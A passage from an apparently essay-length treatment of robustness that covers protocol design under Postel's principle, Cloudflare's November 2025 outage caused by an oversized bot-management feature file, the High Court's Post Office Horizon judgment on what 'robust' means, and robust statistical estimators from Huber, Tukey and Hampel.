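Twelve years earlier, Eric Allman had defended a moderate version of Postel's principle in *The Robustness Principle Reconsidered* (2011). Allman wrote Sendmail, an early email program that critics had attacked for accepting too much. His main argument is that tolerance allows protocols to grow. He imagines a protocol whose messages contain a field Y, reserved for future use. Version 1 of the specification requires Y to be zero. A program that follows Postel's rule sets Y to zero when sending but does not check it when receiving. When version 3 gives Y a meaning, the old programs ignore the new values and continue to work. If they had all rejected nonzero values, introducing version 3 would have been nearly impossible.

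Allman admits that the same leniency protects bad senders. A badly written program might never set Y and so transmit whatever was in memory. If receivers don't check Y, the error stays hidden until version 3 starts interpreting the leftover data as instructions, and by then the program may be too popular to exclude.

Thomson and Schinazi have a good answer to the argument from growth. A specification can require receivers to ignore Y until a later version defines it. New values are then expected input, and receivers can handle them without guesswork. The same approach works for the fifth error code in RFC 1122. But a specification can cover only the situations that its writers foresee or can add later, and Thomson and Schinazi accept that their advice does not apply to software that is rarely or never updated. The Architecture Board's approval of the document was "broad but not unanimous",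 because some engineers doubted how widely the advice applies.

Strict rules can also fail. The specification for BGP, the protocol networks use to announce routes to one another, required a network to reset its whole session with a neighbour after receiving an invalid update. Networks often pass on parts of updates without checking them, so a neighbour could lose its session because of another network's error. Many operators ignored the rule and treated only the affected route as withdrawn. A later RFC adopted this more lenient practice and specified precisely how networks should handle each kind of error.

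On security, Allman is closer to the critics. A program that reads digital certificates, the files used to verify a website's identity, should reject any unexpected character because it may be part of an attack. Allman extends the advice to data from inside an organisation. Several programs may write to a company's database, so a program that reads from it should check the data even if the company trusts the database.

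### Cloudflare's feature file

Cloudflare learned this fourteen years later through a problem with its own database. The company's servers stand between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and filtering out attacks. On 18 November 2025 much of that network began returning error pages. ThousandEyes (2025), a network-monitoring service, listed X, OpenAI and Anthropic among the many services affected. Prince (2025) published a detailed account, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, the same day.

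The outage started in Bot Management, a product that uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request to a website comes from a person or an automated program. The model bases its estimate on traits of the request, called *features*. A configuration file lists the features to use. A database query rebuilt this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each new version to its entire network so that the model could respond quickly to new bots.

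At 11:05 UTC, Cloudflare's engineers began to change the database's permissions. Users normally reached the data through a database called "default", while the underlying tables were in another called "r0". Until then, a user who asked for a list of a table's columns saw only those in "default". The change correctly made the columns in "r0" visible too, since users already had access to them. But the query that built the feature file asked for a table's columns without specifying the database, so it now returned the same columns more than once and filled the file with duplicate features.

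The file then went to the proxy, the program that handles visitors' requests. To run faster, the proxy reserves memory in advance for up to 200 features. The model was using about 60, but the new file contained more than 200. (Doubling 60 gives only 120, so many features must have had more than one extra copy. Prince writes that the rows "more than" doubled but does not explain the additional rows.) The code that checked the limit correctly reported an error, but the code that received the error used `unwrap`, a Rust function that extracts a result if there is one and otherwise stops the running thread. There was no result, so the proxy crashed and visitors got an error page.

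Cloudflare's software had therefore detected that the input was invalid, as Ladkin's hospital database does when it receives a temperature outside its declared range. But Cloudflare's programmers had not written a sensible response.

The crash was easy to notice but hard to diagnose. An automated test detected a problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors in Prince's timeline, but the team did not focus on restoring an old copy of the file until 13:37. Only the parts of the database that had received the new permissions produced bad files, so at first the network failed and recovered as good and bad versions alternated. The engineers suspected an attack, and by coincidence Cloudflare's separately hosted status page also went down. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. Thomson and Schinazi favour fatal errors because they draw attention to faults, but they also want the errors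 to reach someone who can fix them, and in this case they reached people trying to visit websites.

### The proxy that kept running

Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of the proxy, FL, to a new one, FL2, and both received the oversized file. FL2 crashed, so it failed the crash-or-hang criterion. FL passed, but Prince confirms that although it returned no errors, it did not generate bot scores properly and gave all traffic a score of zero.

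The harm from the zeros depended on how a customer used the scores. According to Cloudflare's documentation page *Bot scores*, scores run from 1, almost certainly a bot, to 99, almost certainly a person. Zero means "not computed", but a rule that blocks scores below a threshold also blocks zero. One sample rule in Cloudflare's documentation blocks login requests with a score below 30, unless they come from a bot that Cloudflare has verified. On a site with this rule, the old proxy would have shut every human visitor out of the login page while the rest of the site worked normally. Prince reports that customers who blocked bots would have seen large numbers of false positives, and that those who did not use the score in their rules noticed nothing.

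The opposite error, letting bots through, was possible too. Cloudflare also offers ready-made settings that act on scores of exactly 1, or of 2 to 29. If they worked then as the documentation now describes, a score of zero would have triggered neither.

The old proxy was clearly better for a website that did not use bot scores, since it kept the site online. Cloudflare's engineers made a similar choice during the outage when, at 13:05, they switched two of the company's services to an earlier version of the proxy, which had the same fault but did less damage. The comparison is harder for a website that relied on the scores, because a visitor rejected as a bot received a normal-looking refusal based on a score that was never computed, while an error page would at least have shown that something was broken.

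Nothing in Prince's account suggests that the model had learned anything wrong. Cloudflare's later posts call the file an update to the classifier, but the harmful part of that update was a repeated list of features, caused by a change in database permissions. With the correct feature list, the model would have scored the same before and after 11:05 on held-out requests or on requests that an attacker had disguised, because such tests are run while everything around the model works. Zhang and colleagues' definition of robustness covers this failure because it allows a tester to perturb any component of a learned system, but the tester would still have had to think of perturbing the file that lists the features.

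### Fail stale, fail open or fail closed

A program that followed Postel's rule might have removed the duplicate features and carried on, since the meaning was still clear. Customers would have noticed nothing, but perhaps Cloudflare's engineers wouldn't have either, and the faulty query would have stayed in place, where it could cause another program to fail. Logging the duplicates, as RFC 1122 recommends for strange events, would have reduced that risk.

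Cloudflare chose to reject bad files and keep serving traffic. Its plan *Code Orange* (2025), published a month after the outage, identifies two places where the software could have contained the failure. The code that read the file could have fallen back on validated default settings, which at worst would have lost the detector's latest fine-tuning. When the bot detector failed, the proxy could have let traffic through with a passable classification.

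Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) reports that the work was complete by May 2026. If the bot detector now receives a file it cannot read, it keeps using the previous one, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If there is no previous file, it lets traffic through anyway, which Cloudflare calls "fail open". New configuration files also go to a small share of the network first, so monitoring can catch a bad one before it spreads.

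Failing open suits a bot detector because most website owners would rather admit some bots than go offline. It would be a poor choice for Access, Cloudflare's service for controlling who may log in to a company's internal applications. Access failed closed during the November outage, so most users could not log in, but nobody whose login failed reached an application. Cloudflare therefore reviewed each of its services and decided whether reduced functionality was better than no service.

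A second outage, on 5 December 2025, came before the changes were ready. Cloudflare (2025) reports that it lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for 28% of the company's web traffic. To switch off an internal testing tool, engineers had used a mechanism for disabling rules quickly, which they had never used on that type of rule. The proxy skipped the rule as intended, but then tried to read its results, which didn't exist because the rule hadn't run. This time FL, the old proxy that had kept running in November, returned the errors, and FL2 was unaffected. The bug in FL had gone undetected for many years.

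## A court decides whether software was robust: the Post Office Horizon judgment

Horizon, the accounting system of Britain's Post Office, could go wrong without any visible sign. It sometimes recorded sums that did not match the cash in a branch, and the Post Office held the person running the branch responsible for the difference. For years the Post Office answered complaints by saying that no computer system is perfect but that Horizon was "robust". In 2019 the High Court in London had to decide what "robust" meant and whether the description was true.

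### Horizon and the shortfalls

The Post Office introduced Horizon across its branches in 2000. ICL, a company that Fujitsu later absorbed, designed and ran it. Subpostmasters, who ran branches under contract, used Horizon for every sale, bill payment and cash delivery. The system used these records to calculate how much cash and stock a branch should hold at the end of each trading period of four or five weeks. If the branch held less, the account showed a shortfall. The subpostmaster then had to pay the difference or take it on as a debt, even while disputing it. The Post Office also prosecuted some subpostmasters. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015.

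Alan Bates and 583 other current and former subpostmasters sued the Post Office. The sixth judgment in their case, *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), concerned only the Horizon computer system. Both sides had agreed on the questions to be decided, and the third was to what extent Horizon was "robust" and "extremely unlikely to be the cause of shortfalls in branches". Later trials were to decide whether a bug had caused any particular claimant's loss.

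### Four attempts at a definition

In *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, the judge, Fraser (2019), recounts asking each side during closing speeches to point to the definition of "robust" in its own papers. Neither had one ready. The claimants said the word was hard to define except through the rest of the question before the court, and suggested that it had more to do with public relations than with performance. Fraser objected that a low chance of causing shortfalls is a consequence of robustness, not its meaning. The Post Office asked for more time, then argued in a document submitted after the trial that the meaning was a matter for expert opinion. Fraser did not accept this either, because the experts specialised in computers, not language, but he did examine how they had used the term.

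Coyne, the claimants' expert, defined robustness as the ability to withstand adverse conditions, meaning that a system works correctly "in any scenario", even when it receives invalid input, and handles errors effectively. Worden, the Post Office's expert, called that definition inadequate and argued that the word gets its meaning from the phrase "robust against", followed by a particular risk, such as hardware failure, a power cut, user error or fraud. On this view, how robust a system is depends on how many of these risks it addresses and how much of each remains.

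The Post Office eventually accepted Coyne's definition, argued that it did not differ materially from Worden's, and added its own, "the effectiveness of the system in managing the risks of imperfections" and their consequences. Fraser adopted this wording in paragraph 54, together with the ability to withstand adverse conditions. Fraser also wrote there that a robust system is "strong and effective in all or most conditions" and that robustness "does not mean perfection". Fraser thought it rather circular to define "robust" as "robust against" something, but agreed that the experts' definitions did not differ materially.

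The definitions do differ on paper. Coyne's "any scenario" sets no limit on the conditions a system must handle, and no system of Horizon's size could satisfy it. Worden's version names each modifier and depends on how much risk is left, which a tester could at least try to measure. Fraser's "all or most conditions" is loose enough to fit both and sets no tolerance. He later writes that no specific number of bugs marks the point at which Horizon becomes unreliable. But he was right that the definitions did not decide the case. The experts' real disagreement was over whether Horizon had failed if the Post Office later corrected the account.

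### Who corrects the account

The Post Office could change a branch's account by issuing a transaction correction, an adjustment made outside Horizon. Worden counted these corrections among the system's safeguards and called an error "transient" if a correction eventually removed it, even several months later. Fraser tested this approach on an imaginary bug that takes £999.99 from a branch's account. After weeks of investigation, Fujitsu finds the bug and tells the Post Office, which issues a correction. Worden's approach would treat the bug as having had no impact on the account, and Fraser called that "wholly artificial". The parties had agreed that "the Horizon System" meant hardware, software, communications equipment and data centres, so corrections by the Post Office were not part of it. Worden admitted that his opinion would have been rather different without this approach.

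Worden's view has some merit. Both experts had agreed before the trial that robustness also depends on the processes around a system, and a safeguard operated by a person can still be useful. But these corrections protected subpostmasters only when the Post Office, which was claiming the money, recognised the mistake.

A correction could also be wrong and take money that the Post Office was not owed, as happened at Lepton. In October 2012 the branch's records showed that someone had reversed a customer's £76.09 bill payment, and the Post Office issued a correction for that amount. The subpostmaster paid, but he denied reversing anything and brought in a forensic accountant. The Post Office's management data listed the reversal as the subpostmaster's. Gareth Jenkins of Fujitsu then checked the audit data, the only record of keystrokes, and found that the subpostmaster had not made the reversal.

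### The Dalmellington bug

Fraser (2019) goes through the alleged bugs one by one in *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*. One of them came to light at the Dalmellington branch in October 2015. It affected subpostmasters who also ran an "outreach" branch, such as a mobile van or a counter in a village hall, and sent cash there in pouches with barcodes.

Horizon guided users through each task with small programs called scripts. When it forced a user to log out, one script was supposed to close another that had started at log-on, but it did not do so properly, and an unfinished process stayed on the system's list. If the subpostmaster logged back on and recorded a transfer of cash, the software found that the list was not empty and treated the transfer as incomplete. The delivery screen therefore stayed open with the Enter key active. Each further press of Enter repeated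 the last part of the task, which recorded the cash again and printed another receipt.

The Dalmellington transfer was for £8,000. The subpostmaster pressed Enter three more times, and Horizon recorded four transfers totalling £32,000, which was £24,000 more than the amount sent.

In Ballista's terms this was a Silent failure, since nothing crashed and no error appeared. Bookkeeping checks can miss such a fault. Horizon rejected any set of transactions that did not add up to zero, with money received balancing goods or cash handed over. But if a balanced transaction is entered four times, each copy adds up to zero and passes. Searching for repeated pouch numbers does catch the fault, and Fujitsu later used this method to look for earlier cases.

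Fujitsu found 112 possible cases of the Dalmellington bug since February 2010, 65 of them in the first year. Its support centre had received one call about the bug in 2015 and none in the five years before. The Post Office or the subpostmaster had corrected 108 of the 112 at the time, and Fraser accepted that, on the evidence, nobody had ultimately had to pay for a shortfall caused by the bug. The Post Office could therefore present the bug as an imperfection whose consequences it had managed.

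Fraser nevertheless classed the bug's impact as lasting. His objection is sound, although "lasting" is a strained word for shortfalls that had been corrected. Neither company knew about the bug before late 2015, so both had been correcting its effects for more than five years without finding the cause. The Post Office's barrister argued that an outsider could not distinguish this bug from a person accidentally entering a delivery twice. Fraser counted that in the claimants' favour, because it meant the Post Office could mistake a software fault for a subpostmaster's error.

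### Findings for each version

The evidence about bugs came mainly from Fujitsu's records of reported incidents and its log of known errors. Coyne and a team examined about 7,500 of these documents. Worden read about a tenth as many and worked down from the system's design. Fraser found Coyne's conclusions much more reliable, partly for this reason and partly because Worden had relied on information from Jenkins that Coyne never received. Worden did find some bugs that the Post Office and Fujitsu had not known about or had not admitted. By the end of the trial, the Post Office had conceded that there were many bugs and mainly disputed their effects. Fraser counted about 30 that could affect branch accounts. Worden, using the narrower test, accepted that there was strong evidence that at least 12 had caused lasting discrepancies.

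| Version | In use | Fraser's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legacy Horizon | 2000 to 2010 | "not remotely robust" |
| Horizon Online, first form (HNG-X) | 2010 to February 2017 | slightly more robust, but "questionable" |
| Horizon Online, second form (HNG-A) | from February 2017 | "far more robust" than either |

One fault in the first version was the Callendar Square bug, named after a branch in Falkirk. It was in the software that copied data between machines, and it could record a transfer of cash within a branch twice. Anne Chambers of Fujitsu wrote in February 2006 that the problem "has been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". Fraser found that its effects lasted from 2000 to 2010, and found no sign that anyone had told subpostmasters about it.

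Fraser concluded that, in both the first and second versions, there was a material risk that Horizon had caused any given unexplained shortfall. He based his conclusion about the second version on both bugs and Fujitsu's remote access. Fujitsu staff could use that access to change branch data, and the company did not keep proper records of how they used it until about 2017.

The Post Office wanted the court to find that Horizon "is and was very robust" across all nineteen years. Fraser rejected this because the system had become more robust partly through the discovery and repair of bugs in live use, so its good performance in 2019 was not evidence about its performance in 2005. The last version also had errors. An internal Post Office document of May 2018 reports three cases in one week where the recorded value of a foreign currency delivery doubled, including one where £6,219.81 became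 £12,439.62.

These findings do not include a failure rate. The Post Office issued more than 100,000 transaction corrections in many of the years in question, and Fraser took this number as support for the finding of material risk. The number is weak support by itself, because human mistakes also lead to corrections and nobody could say how many were due to bugs. The incident files are better evidence, but they were incomplete during the trial. Fujitsu disclosed about 5,000 more entries from its error log in September 2019, after the trial had ended.

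### Ladkin's four senses

Ladkin published the article on the IEEE definition the year after the judgment, largely in response to it. He distinguishes four senses of "robust" and finds that none of them supported what the Post Office had said about Horizon.

The first is the IEEE sense, which concerns invalid input and comes in degrees, so the question "is Horizon robust?" has no direct answer. The agreed list of questions did not mention invalid input explicitly, and the £8,000 at Dalmellington was valid input. Ladkin wonders why the Post Office's barrister, Anthony de Garr Robinson, introduced a completely different sense from the one engineers use. This criticism fits the barrister's opening speech better than the trial as a whole, because Coyne's definition did mention invalid inputs, the court's question began "to what extent", and Fraser answered in terms of degree, though without numbers.

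De Garr Robinson's own sense is the second. In the opening speech, a robust system was one that works well in the overwhelming majority of cases and has controls that make lasting shortfalls very unlikely when it doesn't. Ladkin considers this closer to reliability, with safeguards added. To show that an operation such as a cash transfer is robust in this sense, somebody has to meet four conditions:

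- A. Determine how reliable the operation is, which means its expected rate of failure and the level of confidence that the evidence supports.
- B. Specify the safeguards and explain how they reduce the harm when the operation fails.
- C. Determine how often the safeguards themselves fail, and whether their failures are independent of one another and of the operation's.
- D. Estimate, to a required level of confidence, the probability that the operation and all its safeguards fail together.

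To illustrate condition D with invented figures, suppose that one transaction in 10,000 goes wrong and that the safeguards miss one error in 100. If the two kinds of failure are independent, one transaction in a million results in an uncorrected error. Horizon handled about six million transactions a day, so there would be about six uncorrected errors every day. Independence is also doubtful. Ladkin points out that an operation and its safeguards may need the same database, so one fault can disable them all. Multiplying the two rates then gives the wrong answer.

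The Post Office never met these conditions. Worden's statistical exercise concluded that bugs had not caused the claimants' shortfalls, but Fraser found its assumptions so flawed that it had no evidential value. The records needed even for condition A did not exist. The claim is therefore unsupported, but not necessarily false. Ladkin goes further, writing that Horizon failed the second sense because it had produced "phantom transactions", which no user had started. But Ladkin concedes that the barrister's definition does not explicitly cover such transactions. Some examples of failure also cannot refute a claim about how rare failures are.

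Ladkin takes the third sense from the 2010 trial of Seema Misra, a subpostmaster. The prosecutor told the jury that Horizon was not perfect but "a pretty robust system", and that Misra would have noticed any real computer problem from the screen or the printouts. "Robust" here meant that errors are obvious to the user. When the defence raised the Callendar Square bug, the prosecution replied that the bug did not apply because computer problems should be obvious. The jury convicted Misra, and the court sentenced her to prison. Fraser's findings contradict the prosecutor's assumption, since the phantom transactions were not immediately detectable as computer errors.

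The fourth sense is the statistician George Box's, in which a robust answer holds up even if its assumptions are slightly wrong. Ladkin includes it because it resembles the prosecution's argument that the system is imperfect but its output can still be trusted. Box's sense suits estimates, where a result near the true value is useful, but it cannot apply to a ledger. If a customer pays £31.34, the system has to record exactly £31.34, and "£30, give or take a bit" is a wrong entry. In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, the tolerance for each transaction is zero.

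### The inquiry and the presumption about computers

A public inquiry under Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025), the volume covers the "disastrous" effect on the people involved and their compensation, so it adds little about the bugs. The Independent reports that the inquiry found a "real possibility" that 13 people killed themselves as a result of what they went through, and concluded that Post Office managers should have known the system was faulty. The remaining volumes have been delayed. Williams was still reporting on their progress a year later, in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (2026), and Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* said parliament was unlikely to receive them before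 September 2026.

A change in English criminal law had made it harder to challenge Horizon's figures. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer's records to prove that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the section after the Law Commission, an official law-reform body, concluded that it "serves no useful purpose", according to the Law Society Gazette. Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Expert Witness Institute's *Call for evidence Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* explains that if a defendant can show that the software may have malfunctioned, the burden of proof moves to the side relying on the software.

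A subpostmaster had little chance of showing this. Branches could access Horizon's transaction logs for only 42 days, later 60, and the keystroke records were in an archive that the Post Office itself could reach only through Fujitsu. A bug like Dalmellington also left an account that looked like human error. The old rule would have placed the burden on the party with access to the incident files. It would not necessarily have exposed the bug, because a Fujitsu engineer who did not know of it could have testified honestly that the system was working.

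In January 2025 the UK Government asked for views on changing the presumption, in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). It suggested that a change could help defendants question computer evidence. According to the Law Society Gazette, the Ministry of Justice also warned that cases could slow down if prosecutors had to prove that every device was working. The presumption was still in force after the inquiry's first volume appeared, when Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* called for urgent reform.

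## Estimating a centre from contaminated data: robustness in statistics

George Box's sense of "robust" comes from statistics, where a basic task is to find the centre of a set of measurements. If several people weigh the same parcel, for example, their readings may differ a little, and somebody has to settle on one weight. The average works very well if all the readings are equally good, but a single bad one can ruin it. Since the 1950s statisticians have developed estimators (rules for turning data into an estimate) that cope with a share of bad data, along with a theory of how much protection each one gives and how much precision it loses when the data are good.

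### One mistyped measurement

Suppose five readings of a parcel's weight, in kilograms, are 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2. Their mean, or average, is 10.0, and so is their median, the middle value when the readings are in order. Now suppose somebody mistypes the last reading as 102.

Mean: (9.8 + 9.9 + 10.0 + 10.1 + 102) / 5 = 141.8 / 5 = 28.36

Median: the middle of 9.8, 9.9, **10.0**, 10.1, 102 = 10.0

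The mean is now far from every reading. The median has not changed, and would not have changed if the typist had entered 1,020 instead.

In 1964 Peter Huber proposed an estimator that lies between the two. The mean is the value T at which the deviations x − T add up to zero. Huber kept that condition but capped each deviation at a cutoff k:

ψ(x₁ − T) + … + ψ(xₙ − T) = 0

Here ψ(u) equals u if u lies between −k and k, equals k if u is larger, and equals −k if u is smaller. With k = 0.3, the reading of 102 counts as a deviation of only 0.3. If the other four readings lie within the cutoff, the condition becomes

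(9.8 − T) + (9.9 − T) + (10.0 − T) + (10.1 − T) + 0.3 = 0

so 4T = 40.1 and T = 10.025. The four readings do lie within the cutoff, since the farthest, 9.8, is 0.225 away. A very large k turns this estimator into the mean, and a k close to zero turns it into the median.

Deleting the 102 would give 9.95, the mean of the other four readings. Huber's estimate is closer to the original 10.0 because it still counts the mistyped reading as high, and the correct value, 10.2, was high. The statistician Charles Winsor recommended this approach to wild values. *John Tukey and Robustness* (Kafadar, 2003) quotes his principle, as recorded by his pupil John Tukey, that the size of a wild observation is untrustworthy but its direction "is worthy of attention". The direction can also be wrong, as when 9.8 is mistyped as 98.

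### From Box's tests to Tukey's question

The word "robustness" seems to have entered statistics in a 1953 paper by Box, according to Kafadar. The paper was about tests, which statisticians use to decide whether a difference in the data could be due to chance. Each test has a stated rate of false alarms, such as 5%, which statisticians had usually calculated by assuming that the data follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. Box wrote that some tests had a "remarkable property of 'robustness' to non-normality", but that tests for comparing the spread of two groups did not. In Freiesleben and Grote's scheme, the target was the rate of false alarms and the modifier was the shape of the distribution.

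In a 1960 paper, Tukey shifted attention to *efficiency*, asking how it changes when a few measurements come from a wider distribution than the rest. An estimator is 70% efficient if it needs 100 measurements to reach the precision that the best possible estimator reaches with 70.

The question concerned two measures of spread. The standard deviation squares each measurement's distance from the mean, averages the squares and takes the square root. The mean deviation averages the distances themselves. The statistician Ronald Fisher had shown in 1920, in a dispute with the astronomer Arthur Eddington, that the mean deviation is only 88% as efficient as the standard deviation on normal data. Tukey asked whether this relative efficiency would rise, fall or stay the same if a few measurements were added from a second normal distribution with the same centre and three times the standard deviation.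 He told readers to give this "long and careful thought" and then turn over two pages.

The mean deviation becomes more efficient than the standard deviation once only 0.18% of the measurements come from the wider distribution. (Kafadar first gives a figure ten times as high and then Huber's correction.) At 5%, the same calculation makes the mean deviation about twice as efficient. This happens because the standard deviation uses squared distances, so a measurement six units from the mean adds 36 to the sum of squares but only 6 to the sum of distances. Hampel (1973) reports in *Robust Estimation* that, of the statisticians Tukey asked, only Fisher expected a large effect.

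Earlier authors had noticed that real errors are not quite normal, and Eddington had noticed that the mean deviation sometimes did better in practice than the standard deviation. Tukey recognised that standard methods could be extremely sensitive to departures from normality too small to detect. For example, a statistician would hardly notice if two measurements in a thousand were slightly too far from the centre. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, considers this sensitivity to small departures Tukey's decisive insight.

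Bad data are also much more common than two in a thousand. Hampel collected figures from several fields. A spot check of medical data in one clinic found gross errors in 8% to 12% of the values. A study of earthquake readings from different stations found 5% certain errors and another 2% suspected ones. For industrial data, one experienced analyst considered error rates from under 1% to 20% usual, and an error-free set of about 3,000 points exceptional. Hampel concluded that 5% to 10% wrong values "seem to be the rule rather than the exception". Even large, carefully collected data sets in astronomy and land surveying had more extreme values than the normal distribution predicts.

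### Huber's worst case

Tukey had tried one kind of contamination. Huber's 1964 paper allowed every kind, using a model that is now standard:

(1 − e)F + eH

Each measurement comes from a distribution F with probability 1 − e and from another distribution H with probability e. F is the distribution that the statistician assumes, usually the normal, and e is the contamination, a small fraction such as 0.05. H can be any other distribution, and the statistician does not have to know which. It might be Tukey's wider normal distribution, or it might put every bad value at 102. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, calls Huber's paper the founding paper of a "stability theory of statistical procedures", because it gave the first comprehensive mathematical definition of what it means for a model to be approximately right.

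Huber then treated the choice of an estimator as a game against an opponent who picks H. An estimate varies from one sample to the next, and its variance (the square of the standard deviation) measures by how much. For each estimator, the opponent picks the H that makes this variance largest in large samples. The statistician picks the estimator for which this largest variance is smallest, which is called the *minimax* estimator. If H is symmetric around the true centre, the minimax estimator is the one with the cutoff. The best k depends on how much contamination the statistician wants to guard against. It is 1.95 standard deviations of the clean data for 1% contamination and 1.14 for 10%.

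To compare estimators across sample sizes, statisticians multiply the variance by the number of measurements, n. For the mean of clean data with a standard deviation of 1, the result is 1. With 10% contamination, it never exceeds 1.49 for Huber's estimator, whichever symmetric H the opponent picks. It can reach 1.94 for the median and has no upper limit for the mean. Making the bad values more extreme doesn't help the opponent against Huber's estimator, because every value beyond the cutoff counts the same. The least favourable mixture is therefore fairly mild, and Hampel describes it as normal in the middle, with tails that fall off exponentially.

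The assumption of symmetry matters because errors that all fall on one side, like the 102, shift the estimate as well as making it more variable. If 10% of the measurements are far too high, five-ninths of the good measurements fall below the median instead of half, which puts the median 0.14 standard deviations above the true centre. More data reduce the random error but not this bias. The two are typically equal with about 100 measurements, and with 10,000 the bias is ten times the random error. Huber found that the median has the smallest worst-case bias, so some error of this size is unavoidable. Vepakomma, in *Robustness in train and test time*, puts it at the order of e, and adds that taking the median of each coordinate separately makes the error grow with the square root of the number of dimensions. Jaeckel (1971), in *Robust Estimates of Location*, extended Huber's game to lopsided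 contamination by scoring estimators on their mean squared error, which combines bias and variance.

Huber's later textbook lists three requirements for a robust method, which the web page *Robust statistics* summarises:

1. It should be nearly as efficient as the best method if the assumed model is right.
2. Small deviations from the model should make its performance only slightly worse.
3. Somewhat larger deviations should not cause a catastrophe.

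The mean meets the first requirement perfectly but fails the other two. The requirements also set different tolerances for different parts of the domain, whereas Freiesleben and Grote's formula uses a single α for the whole domain.

*Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building* (Box, 1979) gives a broader definition, under which a procedure is robust if its answers are "insensitive to departures, of a kind which occur in practice, from ideal assumptions". Experience, rather than a formula, determines which departures count. The definition also covers departures from assumptions that Huber's model keeps, such as the independence of measurement errors.

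### Influence and breakdown

Frank Hampel, in a 1968 dissertation at Berkeley, developed two measures that describe an estimator without reference to any particular H. The *influence function* gives the effect of a tiny amount of contamination at a single point x:

IF(x) = limit, as e → 0, of [T((1 − e)F + eδₓ) − T(F)] / e

T(F) is the estimator's value for the distribution F, and δₓ is the distribution that puts all its probability at x. For the mean, the contaminated value is (1 − e)μ + ex, where μ is the true mean. Subtracting μ and dividing by e gives x − μ. A bad value's influence on the mean therefore grows in proportion to its distance from μ, without limit. For the median of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the influence is 1.25 for any value above the centre and −1.25 for any value below. For Huber's estimator with k = 1.5, it rises steadily to 1.73 at the cutoff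 and stays there.

Tukey used a version for actual samples, the *sensitivity curve*, which is n times the change in the estimate when one more value is added to make a sample of n. All three estimators give 9.95 for the four good readings that remained in the parcel example. Adding 102 gives a sensitivity of 5 × (28.36 − 9.95) = 92.05 for the mean, 0.25 for the median and 0.375 for Huber's estimator. If the added value is 1,020 instead, the mean's sensitivity rises to 1,010.05 and the other two stay the same.

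Hampel's second measure, the *breakdown point*, is the smallest fraction of bad data that can drive the estimate arbitrarily far off. A single bad value can do this to the mean, so the mean's breakdown point is one in five for the parcel's five readings and falls towards 0 as the sample grows. The median of five readings stays within the range of the good readings when two are bad, but if three are bad on the same side, the middle value is a bad one. In large samples the median's breakdown point is 50%. No sensible estimator of a centre can do better, because a bad majority could look exactly like a good set of readings around some other value.

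Trimmed means lie between these extremes. A 10% trimmed mean discards the lowest 10% and the highest 10% of the values and averages the rest, and its breakdown point is 10%. Choosing a breakdown point means deciding how much of the data may be bad before all guarantees lapse.

Hampel calls the breakdown point "weak and simple", but important. It doesn't measure how wrong the estimate can be before it breaks down. If 40% of the measurements are far too high, the median hasn't broken down, but it is 0.97 standard deviations too high, which makes it useless for many purposes. Huber thinks some statisticians came to overvalue high breakdown points, partly because of Tukey's influence and partly because of a paper Huber co-wrote. In his view, uncritically insisting on a breakdown point near 50% is as foolish as uncritically using a method whose breakdown point is below 5%.

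### The price of protection

The median withstands a lot of bad data, but statisticians don't always use it because it has low efficiency on good data. Tukey's contamination model, in which the bad data come from a normal distribution three times as wide, shows how large the loss of efficiency is.

Let the good measurements have a standard deviation of 1, and so a variance of 1. The bad ones have a standard deviation of 3 and a variance of 9. A single measurement from the mixture has variance (1 − e) × 1 + e × 9 = 1 + 8e. Averaging n measurements divides the variance by n, so for the mean

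n × variance = 1 + 8e

For the median of a large sample, a standard result is n × variance = 1 / (4f²), where f is the height of the distribution's curve at its centre. The more the data crowd around the centre, the more precisely the middle value locates it. The good distribution has height 1/√(2π) there, and the bad one, being three times as wide, is a third as high. The mixture's height is therefore

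f = [(1 − e) + e/3] / √(2π) = (1 − 2e/3) / √(2π)

and substituting this gives, for the median,

n × variance = (π/2) / (1 − 2e/3)²

The table also includes Huber's estimator with a cutoff of 1.5. Its figures come from a similar large-sample formula, the average of ψ² divided by the square of the share of data within the cutoff.

| Contamination | Mean | Median | Huber's estimator (k = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
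| 0% | 1.00 | 1.57 | 1.04 |
| 1% | 1.08 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 5% | 1.40 | 1.68 | 1.16 |
| 10% | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.30 |

On clean data, someone who uses the median needs 157 measurements to match the precision of a mean of 100. The two are about equal at 10% contamination. (Hampel writes that the mean is already worse there. By these formulas the median is still behind by a fraction of a percent, and overtakes the mean just above 10%.)

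Huber's estimator is only 4% less efficient than the mean on clean data, and it beats the mean as soon as about one measurement in 150 comes from the wider distribution. Hampel's figures put most real data sets well above that level of contamination. Trimmed means do similarly well. Hampel reports that a mean with 6% trimmed stays above about 95% efficiency for all contamination up to 10%, while the ordinary mean drops to about 70%. The trade-off is unusually favourable when estimating a centre, whereas image classifiers that withstand tampering are generally less accurate on untouched images.

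Three times the normal spread is also mild contamination. If 10% of the measurements are bad and have ten times the normal spread, the large-sample variance is 10.9 for the mean and 1.90 for the median, in units of the clean-data variance divided by the sample size. The median is therefore much less precise than the mean on clean data, but loses little further precision when the contamination is severe.

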